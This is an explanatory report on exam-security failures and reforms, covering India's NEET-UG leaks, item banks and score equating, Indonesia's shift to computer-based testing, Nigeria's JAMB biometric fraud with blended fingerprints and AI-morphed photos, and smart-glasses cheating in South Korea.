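Printing question papers at the exam centre removes the need for a commercial press, trucks and bank vaults, but it leaves thousands of places where someone can photograph a freshly printed page. The printing also has to be fast. NEET-UG 2024 had 4,750 centres and more than 2.3 million candidates, or nearly 500 per centre. If each booklet had 24 pages, an average centre would have to print about 12,000 pages. At 100 pages a minute, one printer would take two hours. Four would take half an hour, but putting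 four in every centre would require 19,000 printers, plus spares.

That half hour is when the paper is most exposed. If candidates are already inside and have handed in their phones, a thief has to find another way to get the answers to them. If printing starts while candidates are still at home or in a nearby hotel, the scheme protects the paper little better than a strongroom would. A power cut or a jammed printer could delay the exam, so each centre would need backup power and perhaps a sealed emergency paper, which would itself need guarding.

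The committee asked for a pilot before the NTA relied on this system. It also suggested showing the questions on a computer screen while candidates answer on paper, which would avoid the printing problem but require a computer for every candidate.

### Marks that identify a copy

A tracing mark shows which copy of the paper someone photographed. It can be visible, like a serial number or the candidate's name on every page, or hidden in tiny differences in spacing or layout. If photographs appear online, the exam body can read the mark and look up where that copy was. KNEC has printed candidates' details on their question papers since 2024.

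Identifying marks make it riskier to photograph a paper, though they don't stop the photograph from spreading. They also help an exam body work out how far a leak has gone. In a theft like the one in Hazaribagh, the number on a photographed booklet could lead investigators to one trunk in one school. Printing at the centre makes it easier to put a different code on every copy.

A thief can crop out a visible mark or retype the questions. Hidden marks in the layout survive cropping better but not retyping, and AI can now turn a photograph into clean text in seconds. Tracing marks are useless against a leak from memory, like the one alleged in 2026. An exam body could give each translator slightly different wording so that leaked text could be traced to its source, but a paraphrase would remove that clue too. The exam body would also need to check carefully that the differences didn't change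 the answer.

### What India had carried out by May 2026

The Radhakrishnan committee made 101 recommendations in October 2024. Nineteen months later, Newslaundry's *Behind NEET’s cancelled exam are 22 lakh students* found that the government had ignored most of them and cited a newspaper report that it had acted on only a couple.

| Recommendation | Position in May 2026, according to Newslaundry |
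|---|---|
| Encrypted delivery with printing at the centre | No pilot |
| Computer-based exam in several sessions | Not adopted for NEET-UG |
| At least 1,000 secure centres in government institutions | Not started |
| More permanent staff | Three joint directors in post out of 16 new positions; 43 contract workers |
| Biometric identity checks at entry | Carried out |
| Coordination with state and district authorities | Carried out |

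Newslaundry also says that the government never formed the steering committee meant to oversee the reforms. But *NTA must publish 'implementation roadmap' for reforms recommended by HLCE* (Chettri, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee said such a body already existed, headed by Radhakrishnan. If it did exist, it had produced few visible results by May.

Officials quoted in Telangana Today's *Same experts handling NEET paper setting, translation led to exam compromise* (2026) said the NTA had followed the CBI's advice on transporting and handling papers in 2025 and 2026. They argued that "technically" no leak occurred in 2026. That is a poor defence, since the real questions got out, but it shows that the NTA had prepared for a repeat of the previous theft. Even the committee's main proposal, encrypted delivery, would have protected the paper only after the accused experts had seen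 it. The committee's rules for the experts' workrooms were more relevant and far cheaper.

In August, after the cancellation, the government ordered four levels of checking for each paper, guards from a federal security force and the removal of 600 experts, according to Free Press Journal's *NTA Overhaul After NEET And UGC-NET Lapses As 600 Experts Removed*. Four levels of checking should catch more mistakes but could also let more people see the full paper. Removing so many experts could also increase access to the papers if the NTA is slow to replace them and gives those who remain several jobs each. In October the CBI sent the government a report that again criticised experts' access to the final papers, according to Hindustan Times' *CBI flags lapses at NTA, suggests key measures on NEET-UG paper leak* (2026).

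### What AI adds once a paper is out

There is no mention of AI in published accounts of the 2026 charge sheet or in the Supreme Court's account of the 2024 theft. In 2024 the ring allegedly used medical students to solve the paper. In 2026 the questions came from subject experts, and the files on sale already included answers. The chatbot allegation in Telangana concerned answers sent during an exam, not a paper leaked beforehand. So there is no good evidence yet that AI has caused or spread a major leak of this kind, although investigators may not have looked for AI use.

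AI would still make a leak more useful to the people who get it, most obviously by saving time. The solvers in 2024 needed perhaps an hour. A current model could answer the questions in minutes, so cheats could still use a paper stolen much closer to the start of the exam. Exam bodies that open or print papers 45 minutes beforehand should no longer assume that solving them will take most of that time.

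With worked explanations, buyers can learn the method as well as the letter of the right answer. This helps when the exam lists the options in a different order or uses different numbers in a calculation, and it may later help a candidate answer questions about a suspicious score.

The accused experts allegedly had access to the questions through translation work, and the questions later reached candidates in several states. AI translation could widen the market for leaked papers, because a ring with a paper in one language can now produce passable versions in others within minutes, without hiring a translator who might tell someone. AI could also turn an expert's short notes into full questions with four plausible options, though it might fill in some details incorrectly.

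Using AI to reword leaked questions is more worrying because it could make leaks harder to detect. A teacher in Rajasthan reportedly raised the alarm in 2026 after noticing how closely a guess paper matched the exam. If someone had used AI to rewrite all the questions and mix them with several hundred others, the match would have been much harder to see. Coaching operators could present the result as an ordinary mock test, and their students might never know where the questions came from.

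Brokers have less reason to reword the questions they sell, because buyers pay for an exact match. A customer who owes only if 150 questions match will not be happy with 150 paraphrases. Rewording suits an insider who teaches a small class and wants good results without attracting attention. Officials believe the 2026 leak would never have come to light if it had stayed in the experts' classes.

After the exam, exam bodies can use AI to look for these disguised copies by comparing guess papers and mock tests with the real questions, in meaning as well as wording. Coaching companies predict some topics correctly every year, so a few matches prove little. A mock test that shares unusual details with the real exam in question after question would be much harder to explain as good prediction, and investigators could then ask who wrote it and when.

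## Choosing between one paper sitting and computer-based sessions

A leaked NEET-UG paper is valuable because every candidate answers the same questions on the same afternoon. An exam body can make a leak less valuable by giving candidates different questions, either in several versions of the paper or on computers that draw from an item bank (a large store of tested questions). It then has to convince candidates that scores from different tests are comparable.

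### What one leaked question is worth

When everyone sits the same paper, a leaked NEET-UG question is worth the full four marks to any buyer who would otherwise have left it blank. Shuffling the questions doesn't change that. If there are four papers with entirely different questions and buyers can't tell which one they will get, a leaked question's average value falls to one mark.

In a computer-based test, candidates usually sit in sessions over several days, and software can pick a different set of questions for each of them. Suppose the bank holds 3,000 physics questions and each candidate answers 45, at four marks each. A leaked question then has a 1.5% chance of appearing in a given candidate's test, so knowing its answer adds an average of 0.06 marks. A candidate would have to learn 1,000 leaked answers to gain 60 marks, and might gain more by studying physics.

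The exam body loses much of this protection if its question bank is small. It could instead write a new paper for each session, but 20 sessions of 180 questions would need 3,600 questions a year. If it reuses some questions between sessions, Monday's candidates can tell Tuesday's what to expect.

| Format | Value of a question leaked beforehand | Value of a question photographed in the hall |
|---|---|---|
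| One paper, one day | 4 marks to every buyer | 4 marks to everyone who gets the answer in time |
| Same questions, shuffled | 4 marks to every buyer | 4 marks, if the helper sends the answer and not just its letter |
| Four different papers | 1 mark on average | 4 marks to the quarter of candidates with that paper |
| Item bank of 3,000 per 45 questions | 0.06 marks on average | 4 marks to the candidate who took the photograph, almost nothing to others |

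When everyone has the same paper, a team outside can solve it once and send the answers to hundreds of customers. Drawing different questions for each candidate from an item bank used to make this unprofitable, because the team had to solve each customer's questions separately. AI removes most of this obstacle, since it can answer each candidate's questions for almost nothing. An item bank therefore protects well against leaks and shared answers, but very poorly against one candidate with smart glasses.

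### Making scores from different papers comparable

Equating is the statistical adjustment that makes scores from different versions of an exam comparable. Indian officials usually call it normalisation. Suppose an exam body splits its candidates at random into two large groups. Paper A has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) of 10. Paper B has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 12.5. Because the groups are random, they should be equally able, so the differences must come from the papers. The simplest method matches scores that are equally many standard deviations from the mean:

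score on B = 55 + (12.5 ÷ 10) × (score on A − 60)

A candidate with 70 on Paper A is one standard deviation above the mean. The equivalent score on Paper B is 55 + 12.5, or 67.5.

Converting scores from one paper to the other's scale is reasonable on average but can feel unfair to individuals. A candidate with 69 on Paper A ranks below one with 67 on Paper B, and neither can check the calculation without knowing how everybody else did. The method is weakest at the top, where candidates compete for the best places. A perfect 100 on Paper B converts to 96 on Paper A, which ranks below a 97 on the easier Paper A. Exam bodies can avoid some of these odd results by matching candidates by rank instead, but the top of the scale then depends on very few people.

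Equating also fails if the groups are not equally able. If the papers are equally hard but weaker candidates take Paper B, the formula gives them marks they haven't earned. Cheating has a similar effect. If 5% of candidates in one session cheat and gain 30 marks each, the session's mean rises by 1.5 marks. Honest candidates in that session then lose about 1.5 marks (ignoring the change in spread), because their paper looks easier than it was.

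Putting some of the same questions in both papers would show whether one group was stronger, but those questions would also be the most valuable to leak.

India's health ministry, which oversees medical education, preferred a single session for NEET-UG. An official quoted in ThePrint's *NTA ‘structurally incapacitated’, NEET-UG shift to computer mode won’t fix integrity* (2026) said the ministry wanted to avoid complaints that one set of questions was easier than another. The Radhakrishnan committee nevertheless favoured several sessions for exams with more than about 200,000 candidates. Careers360's *NTA Overhaul* reports that the committee wanted the exam body to settle the method for adjusting scores between sessions and explain it publicly for each test. The exam body should also assign sessions at random and publish the spread of scores in each one, so that outsiders can repeat the calculation.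 Some candidates who lose marks would still be unhappy, but a rigged adjustment would be much harder to hide.

### What happened when Indonesia moved to computers

The best evidence on computer-based exams comes from Indonesia's grade 9 exam, which largely determined who got into which senior secondary school. Schools often helped students cheat. Some teachers handed out answer keys or corrected the answer sheets before sending them off, and local governments pressed schools for high scores for the sake of prestige. The government increased the number of different test booklets in each room from two to five in 2011, and to 20 in 2013. But when it started checking answers for suspicious patterns in 2015, a third of junior secondary schools fell below its threshold for honest results.

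The government began moving the exam to computers that same year. Software drew each student's questions from a bank of 30,000 per subject and marked the answers automatically, so teachers had nothing to leak or correct. The programme grew from 40 schools in 2015 to 43,841 in 2019, or 78% of the total.

*Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) used this gradual rollout to measure the effect. It compared the change in scores at schools that switched in 2017, 2018 or 2019 with the change at schools still using paper in 2019. This method, difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between schools and any change in difficulty that affected everyone. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the switch, which their scores since 2010 mostly support. The main analysis covered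 39,420 schools.

Average scores fell by 6.3 points out of 100, or half a standard deviation, in a school's first year of computer-based exams. The drop was larger in maths than in Indonesian or English. Students found the two language exams easier, so they had less reason to cheat on them.

Students who weren't used to computers might also have scored lower, so the researchers separated this effect from that of reduced cheating. Among schools that already had a computer lab and switched in 2017, scores fell by 12.3 points where the 2015 answers had looked suspicious and by 6.8 points elsewhere. For schools that switched in 2019, the falls were 6.8 and 2.1 points. The researchers estimate that reduced cheating explains about four times as much of the drop as poor access to computers. The falls at schools with clean records could mean either that the pattern check had missed some cheating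 or that the computers made the exam a little harder for everyone.

Computer-based testing also revealed inequality that cheating had hidden. When districts still used paper, average scores in the richest fifth were only 0.5 points above those in the poorest fifth. On computers the gap was 6.2 points. A government relying on the paper results could have sent help to the wrong places.

Schools still using paper became more honest too. When another 10% of a district's schools switched to computers, the remaining schools gained about one point on the government's 100-point integrity index. Their exam scores fell significantly only where earlier answers had looked suspicious. Invigilators came from other schools in the district, and Berkhout and colleagues suggest that those whose own schools could no longer cheat may have become stricter. Answer keys may also have become harder to find. The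 data can't show which explanation is right.

The 2024 version of the research found no gain in learning within three years among students who couldn't cheat. An earlier version, *From Cheating to Learning* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2020), reported that scores recovered within two years and interpreted this as a sign of learning. But scores at the comparison schools were also falling as cheating there declined, which made the schools on computers look as if they were catching up. The recovery disappeared once the researchers corrected for this. The government abolished the exam in 2020, so nobody can tell whether a gain would have come later.

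The annual cost of running the exam fell from about $9.2 million to $2.4 million, excluding the large initial cost of computers, servers and internet connections. *Improving administrative data at scale*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, describes a separate experiment in Indian schools in which testing on tablets also significantly reduced cheating.

This is strong evidence that item banks and automatic marking work against cheating organised by schools, but weaker evidence that they would protect NEET-UG, where criminal rings sell answers for large sums and have more reason to attack a computer system. Cheating in a computer-based exam is possible if a candidate can photograph the screen and get an answer from an AI, although Berkhout and colleagues' description of it as virtually impossible may have been nearly true in 2019.

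### How computer-based exams go wrong

Nigeria's UTME shows how much damage one technical mistake can do. In May 2025 the exam body, JAMB, had to offer a resit to 379,997 candidates at 157 centres in Lagos and the south-east, about a fifth of all who took the exam. JAMB said a contractor had failed to install a software update on the servers for those centres, which corrupted the results. The update supported changes that included more shuffling of questions and answers, so a measure against copying contributed to the failure.

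JAMB discovered the fault only after it had released the results and candidates had complained. Comparing the affected centres' results with those in the rest of the country, or with their own from the year before, would probably have revealed it sooner. Exam bodies that mark by computer should make this comparison before they publish results. They should also keep each candidate's original answers, because remarking them is much kinder to candidates than a resit.

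Deliberate attacks are harder to find than mistakes. A computer-based exam has no printed papers to move by lorry or store in bank vaults, but the owner or technician of a test centre may be able to let an outsider control a candidate's machine. India's CBI alleged in 2021 that a private education company had arranged this for candidates in JEE Main, the NTA's engineering entrance exam, at a centre in Haryana. A candidate in such a scheme could pass every search because they would not need to carry anything.

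Using government-owned centres would give private owners fewer opportunities to help candidates cheat, though public employees can take bribes too. An exam body can also cut centre machines off from the internet, install the exam software itself and assign seats at random just before the start. Random seating makes it hard to prepare a computer for a candidate who has paid for help, but it does little if somebody controls the centre's whole network.

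Computer-based sessions may also disadvantage candidates who rarely use a computer. In the Indonesian study, scores fell by up to two points more at schools without a computer lab than at similar schools with one, even when the schools' earlier answers had looked honest. Two points out of 100 would be about 14 marks in NEET-UG, where one question can change a candidate's rank. *NEET UG 2027 CBT plan draws scrutiny* (Kumari, 2026) reports that members of a parliamentary panel raised concerns about marginalised students in July 2026. The High-Level Committee of Experts suggested also using test centres for digital literacy training. Free practice sessions on the real software would help most if they came months before the exam, in places that poor and rural candidates can reach.

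### India's plan for NEET-UG

On 15 May 2026, three days after the NTA cancelled the exam, education minister Dharmendra Pradhan announced that NEET-UG would move to computers in 2027. The Quint quotes him as saying that paper answer sheets were the root cause of the leak. This is hard to reconcile with the CBI's later allegation that experts copied the questions while preparing the paper. Pankaj Bansal, a member of the Radhakrishnan committee, told NDTV that computer-based testing should eliminate 95% of the problems, because the biggest weaknesses were in printing and moving paper. His explanation fits the 2024 theft much better than the alleged 2026 leak.

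The Federation of All India Medical Association (FAIMA), which represents doctors and medical students, objected at once. It told ThePrint that leaks and irregularities had also occurred in computer-based exams, some allegedly involving private institutes that helped run the exams. It wanted a committee with a retired Supreme Court judge, a cybersecurity expert and a forensic expert to examine the system before any move. Its lawyer pointed to pending petitions that allege score tampering in NEET-PG, the postgraduate medical entrance exam, which is already computer-based. In a petition to the Supreme Court, FAIMA called the NTA "structurally incapacitated" and asked the court to appoint its own oversight committee for the June retest.

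FAIMA is right that switching to computers can't make a compromised agency honest. But its objection is stronger against the minister's explanation for the change than against the change itself. With a large question bank, a dishonest expert would have very little to sell, even if the NTA had fixed nothing else. The main risk would then come from people who can read the whole bank or alter the marks. They are fewer and easier to watch, but any one of them could do far more harm.

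Capacity is the more immediate obstacle. The NTA can seat about 150,000 candidates in one computer-based session, so 2.2 million would need at least 15 sessions, and ThePrint puts the number at around 20. The Radhakrishnan committee thought that 400 to 500 centres with room for 200,000 to 250,000 candidates were possible within about a year, which would cut the number of sessions to between nine and eleven. In July 2026, *NEET UG 2027 To Be Held As Computer-Based Test Across 1,000 Centres* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported a plan to test about 500,000 candidates a day over five to six days. *NEET-UG 2027* (Senjo, 2026) reported that by September the NTA was still asking for data on the computers and space available in government institutions.

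The government's commitment also weakened. The NTA had told the Supreme Court in an affidavit that it would make the change in the next exam cycle, Free Press Journal reported. Medical Dialogues' *NEET shift to computer-based test under active consideration* reported that a later government affidavit left the final decision until a task force chaired by Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, made its recommendations. The task force then needed more time. By early November the 2027 exam looked likely to stay on paper, according to Hindustan Times' *NEET-UG 2027 may remain in pen-and-paper mode* (2026). Jagran Josh's *NEET UG CBT Mode Only by 2028* (2026) reported that logistical problems ruled out a computer-based exam before 2028, and that the task force's full report was due in January 2027.

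States' reported positions have been inconsistent. Moneycontrol Hindi's *NEET UG 2027* (2026) reported on 2 November that Tamil Nadu and Kerala had concerns about computers and that the government was considering letting candidates choose between paper and computer. About two weeks later, the newspaper Mathrubhumi reported that southern states including Kerala had advised the task force to adopt a computer-based exam. Offering both formats would help candidates who aren't used to computers, but the NTA would still have to keep a paper exam secure. It would also have to equate scores between two self-selected groups that would almost certainly differ in ability.

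A two-stage exam might be a better compromise. Free Press Journal's *Centre Considering JEE-Style Two-Stage Format For NEET-UG, Tells Supreme Court* reports that the government told the court it was considering one modelled on India's engineering entrance exams. Jagran Josh's *NEET Exam Reforms 2027* (2026) reported that Delhi's chief minister was still discussing the idea with the task force in December. The NTA could use many sessions to select perhaps 200,000 candidates, then give them all the same final test at the same time. Equating would then affect who reaches the final, but not which medical place each finalist gets. But a leaked question in the final would again give every buyer full marks on it, so the final would need much better security than the 2026 exam had.

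### Could AI fill an item bank?

NEET-UG has four blocks of 45 questions, so a bank with 3,000 questions for each block would need 12,000. AI can draft that many in hours, and the best models now answer national exam questions almost perfectly, so they should also be good at checking answers. An exam body could have one model write a question and another solve it without seeing the answer key. If they disagree, the question may be ambiguous or the key wrong. But two models can make the same mistake, and a correct question can still be a bad one if its wrong options are silly or it tests a trivial detail.

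People would therefore have to review the drafts, which would take most of the time. Suppose two experts spend 15 minutes each on every draft and reject half of them. Producing 12,000 usable questions would take 12,000 hours, or 300 hours each for 40 experts. Writing them from scratch would probably take several times longer. A bank in English and 12 other languages would also need 144,000 translated questions. The NTA has told the Supreme Court that it will use AI for at least 85% of its translation, according to Free Press Journal. If people spent five minutes checking each translated question, that would still take another 12,000 hours.

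Even expert reviewers find it hard to predict how difficult a question will be for teenagers, so the exam body has to try it on real candidates. A computer-based exam makes this easy. If each of 2.2 million candidates answered five extra unscored questions, the exam body could collect 1,000 answers to each of 11,000 new questions in one year. It would see which were too easy and which strong candidates got wrong surprisingly often. Only about 1,000 people would see each new question, but some would remember it, and coaching companies would pay to hear about it.

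AI could also limit what each insider knows. If 40 experts shared the reviewing equally and two of them checked each draft, each would read about 600 of the 12,000 questions that ended up in the bank. An expert who remembered and sold all 600 would give a buyer nine of the 180 exam questions on average. Those nine questions would be worth 36 marks, compared with the roughly 480 marks reportedly covered by the 2026 guess paper.

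The exam body shouldn't draft secret questions through an ordinary online chatbot, because copies could remain on the company's servers and in the account's history. An open-weight model on computers with no outside connection would avoid this, even if its drafts needed more correction. The finished question bank would still be a very attractive target, since one stolen file could expose years of exams. Storing the bank in separately encrypted parts would be safer, as would keeping enough unused questions elsewhere to replace any part that leaks.

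## Checking that the registered candidate is the one in the seat

A large item bank makes stolen questions nearly useless, but it does not stop a candidate from sending a stronger student to sit the exam. The identity check at the door should catch the impersonator, but in Nigeria's 2025 UTME several thousand candidates allegedly got round it by tampering with their registration records. Most of the alleged cases involved putting two people's fingerprints into one record, and a few involved AI.

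### How a face or fingerprint check decides

At enrolment, a camera or scanner records the candidate's face or fingerprints. Software converts each image into a template, a list of numbers that should vary little between images of the same face or finger. On exam day, the software makes a new template and scores its similarity to the stored one. If the score reaches a threshold set by the exam body, the candidate is allowed in.

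A low match threshold lets in more impostors, and a high one turns away more honest candidates whose photo is old or whose finger is wet. No threshold removes both errors. The software only tests whether the person at the door resembles what is on file, so changing the threshold won't stop an impersonator whose own photo or fingerprint is in the candidate's record.

A candidate can register with a morph, a photograph that blends their face with an impersonator's, so that either person may match it. Many face-recognition systems convert each photo into a vector, called a template, and score two photos by the cosine of the angle between their templates. Two photos of the same person score close to 1, while photos of two strangers, whose templates are roughly at right angles, score about 0. If the threshold is 0.5, a morph whose template is halfway between those of two strangers is about 45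 degrees from each and scores about 0.71 against both, so both people pass. (Real morphs blend the pictures and not the templates, so their scores won't fit this calculation exactly.) The exam body could raise the threshold to 0.75 to reject the morph, but it would then also reject many honest candidates with poor photos.

Candidates can exploit the same weakness without AI by registering combined fingerprints, some their own and some an impersonator's. According to Peoples Gazette, JAMB, which runs the UTME, requires all ten fingers at registration. This helps candidates with a damaged finger, but if five of the ten prints belong to an impersonator and staff accept any finger, either person can get in. If the software instead requires matches on three randomly chosen fingers, all three will be the impersonator's only one time in twelve. However, an honest candidate whose fingers each fail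 1% of the time would then be rejected about 3% of the time.

### What JAMB's committee found

In August 2025 JAMB gave a 23-member special committee the cases of 6,458 candidates suspected of high-tech cheating, according to Adeyemi in *JAMB inaugurates special committee on examination infraction*. JAMB sent 141 ordinary cases to its usual disciplinary committee. The special committee's findings, which are not court verdicts, included 4,251 cases of combined fingerprints, 190 of AI-assisted image morphing and 1,878 false claims of albinism, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *AI-assisted image morphing, finger blending among 6,000 exam fraud cases*.

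Some outlets, including TheCable in *Probe uncovers 4,251 finger print manipulations, 192 AI-driven impersonations in 2025 UTME*, put the morphing cases at 192. The lower figure of 190 is probably right, because BusinessDay reports that the committee recommended cancelling 6,319 results, which is the sum of the three categories if there were 190 morphing cases.

Morphing made up 3% of the cases and involved about one in 10,000 of the 1,955,069 candidates who sat the exam. Combined fingerprints were 22 times as common. The AI share may be larger, because JAMB's registrar, Is-haq Oloyede, linked the albinism claims to altered photographs. News Express' *2025 UTME* quotes him as saying that the AI images had features that would have prompted closer checks if the candidates had not declared albinism. If every false claim came with an altered photo, about a third of the cases would have involved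 AI. Good morphs are also hard to spot, so the committee probably missed some.

The albinism figures appear inconsistent. Inclusive News Network's *2025 UTME* reports Oloyede as saying that 1,787 candidates had declared albinism and fewer than 250 of them were genuine. The committee counted 1,878 false claims, which is more than Oloyede's total for all claims. It may have included other disabilities, since Tyessi's *JAMB Panel Uncovers 4,251 Finger Blends, 190 AI Cheats In 2025 UTME* calls them false disability claims.

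### How the cases came to light

On exam day the scanners rejected the fingerprints of 2,157 candidates, which JAMB (2025) called alarming. Staff investigated and found that a number of them had been involved in registration fraud. JAMB withheld the results of 3,656 candidates whose records contained what it called extraneous fingers. The published accounts don't credit morph-detection software with any of these discoveries.

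The albinism claims stood out in the registration statistics. JAMB had never had as many as 100 such candidates in a year, but a single centre had now registered 450. A suspect in custody then gave information that led JAMB to review every application that declared albinism. In Benin City, an impersonator who had claimed albinism was dark-skinned, a mismatch visible to anyone at the door. Counting unusual registrations by centre takes almost no work, and an exam body can do it before the exam.

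The centres matter because they record the candidates' biometrics, and an operator could hardly fail to notice two people putting their fingers on one scanner. JAMB named centres in Abuja, Kano and Sokoto as complicit, and police were questioning 80 suspects by the time it released the results in May. Ozibo (2025) reported in *UTME 2025* that, according to Oloyede, syndicates had worked with centres to register candidates with several people's prints. In Channels Television's *CBT Centres Culpable In UTME Tech Fraud Will Be Closed, Owners Jailed*, the committee's chairman also blamed negligent employees and attributed 80% of the fraud to parents. He gave no data for that percentage, so it is best read as an impression.

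JAMB (2025) said that many of the impersonators in the blended photos were undergraduates. It also described centre owners who allegedly took control of candidates' computers and submitted answers from elsewhere. An identity check can't stop that, because the registered candidate is in the seat.

### What happened to the candidates and to the 2026 exam

The committee recommended cancelling the results, banning the candidates for one to three years and prosecuting them and their helpers. For those under 18 it preferred counselling and supervised re-registration. The decision was JAMB's. Oloyede had given the committee three weeks because university admissions were about to close and he wanted innocent candidates to have a chance of a place. The deadline meant settling about 300 cases a day, which left little time to hear anyone's explanation.

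For the 2026 exam registration, JAMB made centres use a specified camera system after a review found that some had blended images, according to Nairametrics' *JAMB mandates Microsoft Camera for CBT centres ahead of 2026 UTME registration* (2025). JAMB also took candidates' personal details from the national identity register and did not allow later changes, according to its *Advert 2026 UTME*.

JAMB planned to list candidates it couldn't verify and have them sit the exam, due to run from 16 to 22 April, at designated centres (JAMB, 2026). The education ministry had also begun giving pupils a permanent learner number, partly to curb impersonation. The number makes it harder to register twice, but it isn't proof that the person carrying the exam slip is the registered candidate.

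### Which safeguards would stop a morph

The simplest way to stop candidates from submitting morphed photographs is to have an official take every photograph live and to accept no uploads. In Nigeria, though, staff at some centres allegedly blended the photographs themselves, so it also matters who controls the camera. Software that sends each picture straight to the exam body gives a dishonest operator less chance to replace it. Combined fingerprints need a different remedy, such as an outside inspector or a recording of each enrolment.

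A national identity register provides a second record that the exam centre didn't make. *JAMB introduces facial scan to curb UTME impersonation* (Ezeh, 2026) describes a plan in which candidates will scan their faces live through an app, and the National Identity Management Commission will return a code that confirms or rejects the claimed identity. An impersonator should fail even if the exam registration contains a perfect morph. But the committee also found people with several national identity numbers, so the register has false entries too. The scan also has to take place at the exam hall, because a candidate who passes it at home can still send someone else on the day. *2027 UTME* (Ezeh, 2026) reports that in November JAMB announced a pre-registration app and stronger biometric checks for the 2027 exam.

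Morph-detection software looks for traces of blending. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) summarised its tests of such software in guidelines published in August 2025. Detectors that examine a single photo caught up to 100% of morphs, with 1% false alarms, when they had been trained on morphs from the same tool. With an unfamiliar tool, the detection rate could fall well below 40%. Cheats choose the tool, so it is safer to plan for the lower figure. With 2 million photos, a 1% false-alarm rate would also mean flagging about 20,000 honest candidates, compared with 190 known morphs.

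Other detectors compare the suspect photo with a second one known to be genuine. NIST found these more consistent, with detection rates of 72% to 90% across different morphing tools. At those rates, they would have caught 137 to 171 of Nigeria's 190 morphs. These detectors need a trustworthy live photo anyway, so an exam body should first fix how it takes photographs and use the detector as a backup.

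Comparing all the registrations with one another could expose an impersonator who works for several candidates. This needs a much stricter threshold than the check at the door because two million candidates make about 2 trillion pairs. Even one false match per million comparisons would produce about 2 million false matches, while one per billion would produce about 2,000, which staff could review.

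A second check at university admission is probably the best protection against a paid impersonator, because the real candidate eventually has to turn up to study. The university should compare the new student with a photo and fingerprints taken in the exam hall. The exam-hall photo shows only the person who sat the exam, whereas a morphed registration photo matches both people and so wouldn't reveal the switch. Universities also have fewer people to check and weeks to do it. The check works only if universities carry it out properly and the exam body keeps the records safe until then.

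### What a 1% error costs on exam morning

Suppose 2 million candidates arrive for an exam and the identity-checking software wrongly rejects 1% of honest people. About 20,000 candidates would then need a manual check, or 20 at each of 1,000 centres. At ten minutes per check, a single official would need more than three hours to check them all. If the exam starts in one hour, some honest candidates will miss the beginning, or tired staff will let everybody in without checking them properly. Impostors would soon learn that they could get in by being sent to the manual check.

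Checking candidates' identities is easier in Nigeria than in India because Nigeria spreads the UTME over several days. Its 2,157 fingerprint rejections in 2025 amounted to about 0.1% of candidates, and some of those rejections were correct.

Rescanning helps a candidate who placed a finger badly, but not one whose prints have worn away. JAMB acknowledges that manual work, damage, water and grease can make fingerprints unreadable, and that failed scans have led to anxiety, anger and even violence. Candidates who do manual work are likely to be poorer, so poorer candidates can fail the check more often even though it is the same for everyone.

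JAMB intends to phase out fingerprints within two to three years and expects face scans to end the problem of unverified candidates. That is too optimistic, because face recognition also makes mistakes. If each method wrongly rejects 1% of honest candidates and the errors are independent, accepting a match on either would cut the 20,000 rejections to about 200. It would also give an impostor two chances to pass, so staff should offer the second method only after the first has failed and record each case. Phasing out fingerprints would leave no second method. Face scans also have trouble with identical twins, whom fingerprints can tell apart.

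Face recognition also makes more errors with some groups than with others. In a large NIST evaluation published in 2019, many programs wrongly matched two West or East African people far more often than two Eastern Europeans, in some cases about 100 times as often. Software with a threshold chosen for European faces could let through many more impostors in Nigeria. The programs have improved since, but an exam body should still test the system on its own candidates rather than rely on a supplier's average error rate, and it should publish the results by sex, region and disability. Candidates who really do have albinism need particular care, since the fraud has made their registrations look suspicious.

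When a biometric check rejects a candidate, the fairest response is to take a new photo and fingerprints, let the person sit the exam, and withhold the result until staff have confirmed the person's identity. An impostor would gain nothing, because the result would never be released. JAMB's designated centres allow closer supervision, but an honest candidate may have to travel a long way and wait for another date because a scanner failed.

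All these checks leave the exam body with sensitive data about millions of young people, who can't change their faces or fingerprints if someone steals the files. More than 41,000 of those who registered for the 2025 UTME were under 16. One good feature of JAMB's plan is that the identity commission sends back only a code, so JAMB doesn't need a copy of the national register. Premium Times' *INEC to support JAMB with biometric verification technology* (2026) reports that JAMB has also asked Nigeria's electoral commission to help improve its verification systems. JAMB can use the electoral commission's technology without combining its records with the voters' roll. The exam body should delete the images once the admission check and any appeals are over.

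Some candidates object to the photograph. According to Newstrends' *UTME*, JAMB had to explain that its rule on showing the face during biometric capture did not ban the hijab. A screened booth with female staff would let candidates adjust a headscarf in private.

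## Keeping cameras, smart glasses and earpieces out of the hall

A candidate who passes the identity check may still carry a camera to send out the questions and an earpiece or display to receive the answers. South Korea tried many ways to stop this at the Suneung in November 2026, most of them arranged in four days, and then published the number of people caught.

### Five pairs of glasses in May

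In May 2026, invigilators in Seoul, Mokpo and Daejeon caught three candidates wearing smart glasses at exams for national technical qualifications. The look of the frames had made the invigilators suspicious, according to Financial News' *The Shape of Those Glasses Looks Strange* (2026). The exam body, the Human Resources Development Service of Korea, voided the three results and discarded questions that might have leaked. It also asked the police to find out whether the candidates had used the glasses and whether they had acted as part of an organised scheme.

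The rules for these exams banned electronic devices in general but did not name smart glasses. The exam body wanted to add them to the list of banned devices and to make possession of a device count as cheating, so that it would not have to prove the candidate had used it.

Invigilators found two more pairs of AI glasses that month at TOEIC, an English test that many Korean employers ask for. They noticed both before the test began, so no questions leaked. Park (2026), in *AI glasses used in TOEIC cheating case in Korea for 1st time*, reported that an overseas online shop sold one of the models and the other was not yet on sale in Korea.

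All five detections depended on somebody noticing an odd pair of glasses, but smart glasses are becoming harder to spot. Over the summer, the education ministry told regional offices to ban them from exam rooms and to watch for suspicious behaviour (Jung, 2026, *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble to update exam*). One medical school had already told its invigilators to look for unusually thick frames. But in July a major manufacturer unveiled a slim, light pair that is hard to tell from ordinary glasses, so that advice may not be useful for long.

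### The top scorer in the front row

On 15 November the top scorer in the year's tax accountant exam confessed to cheating with a miniature camera, a smartphone and generative AI. He had answered 159 of 160 questions correctly in the first stage in April and scored 663 out of 800 in the written stage in July (Jung, 2026, *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI*). He confessed to having cheated this way in another exam too, the first round of the test for certified public accountants.

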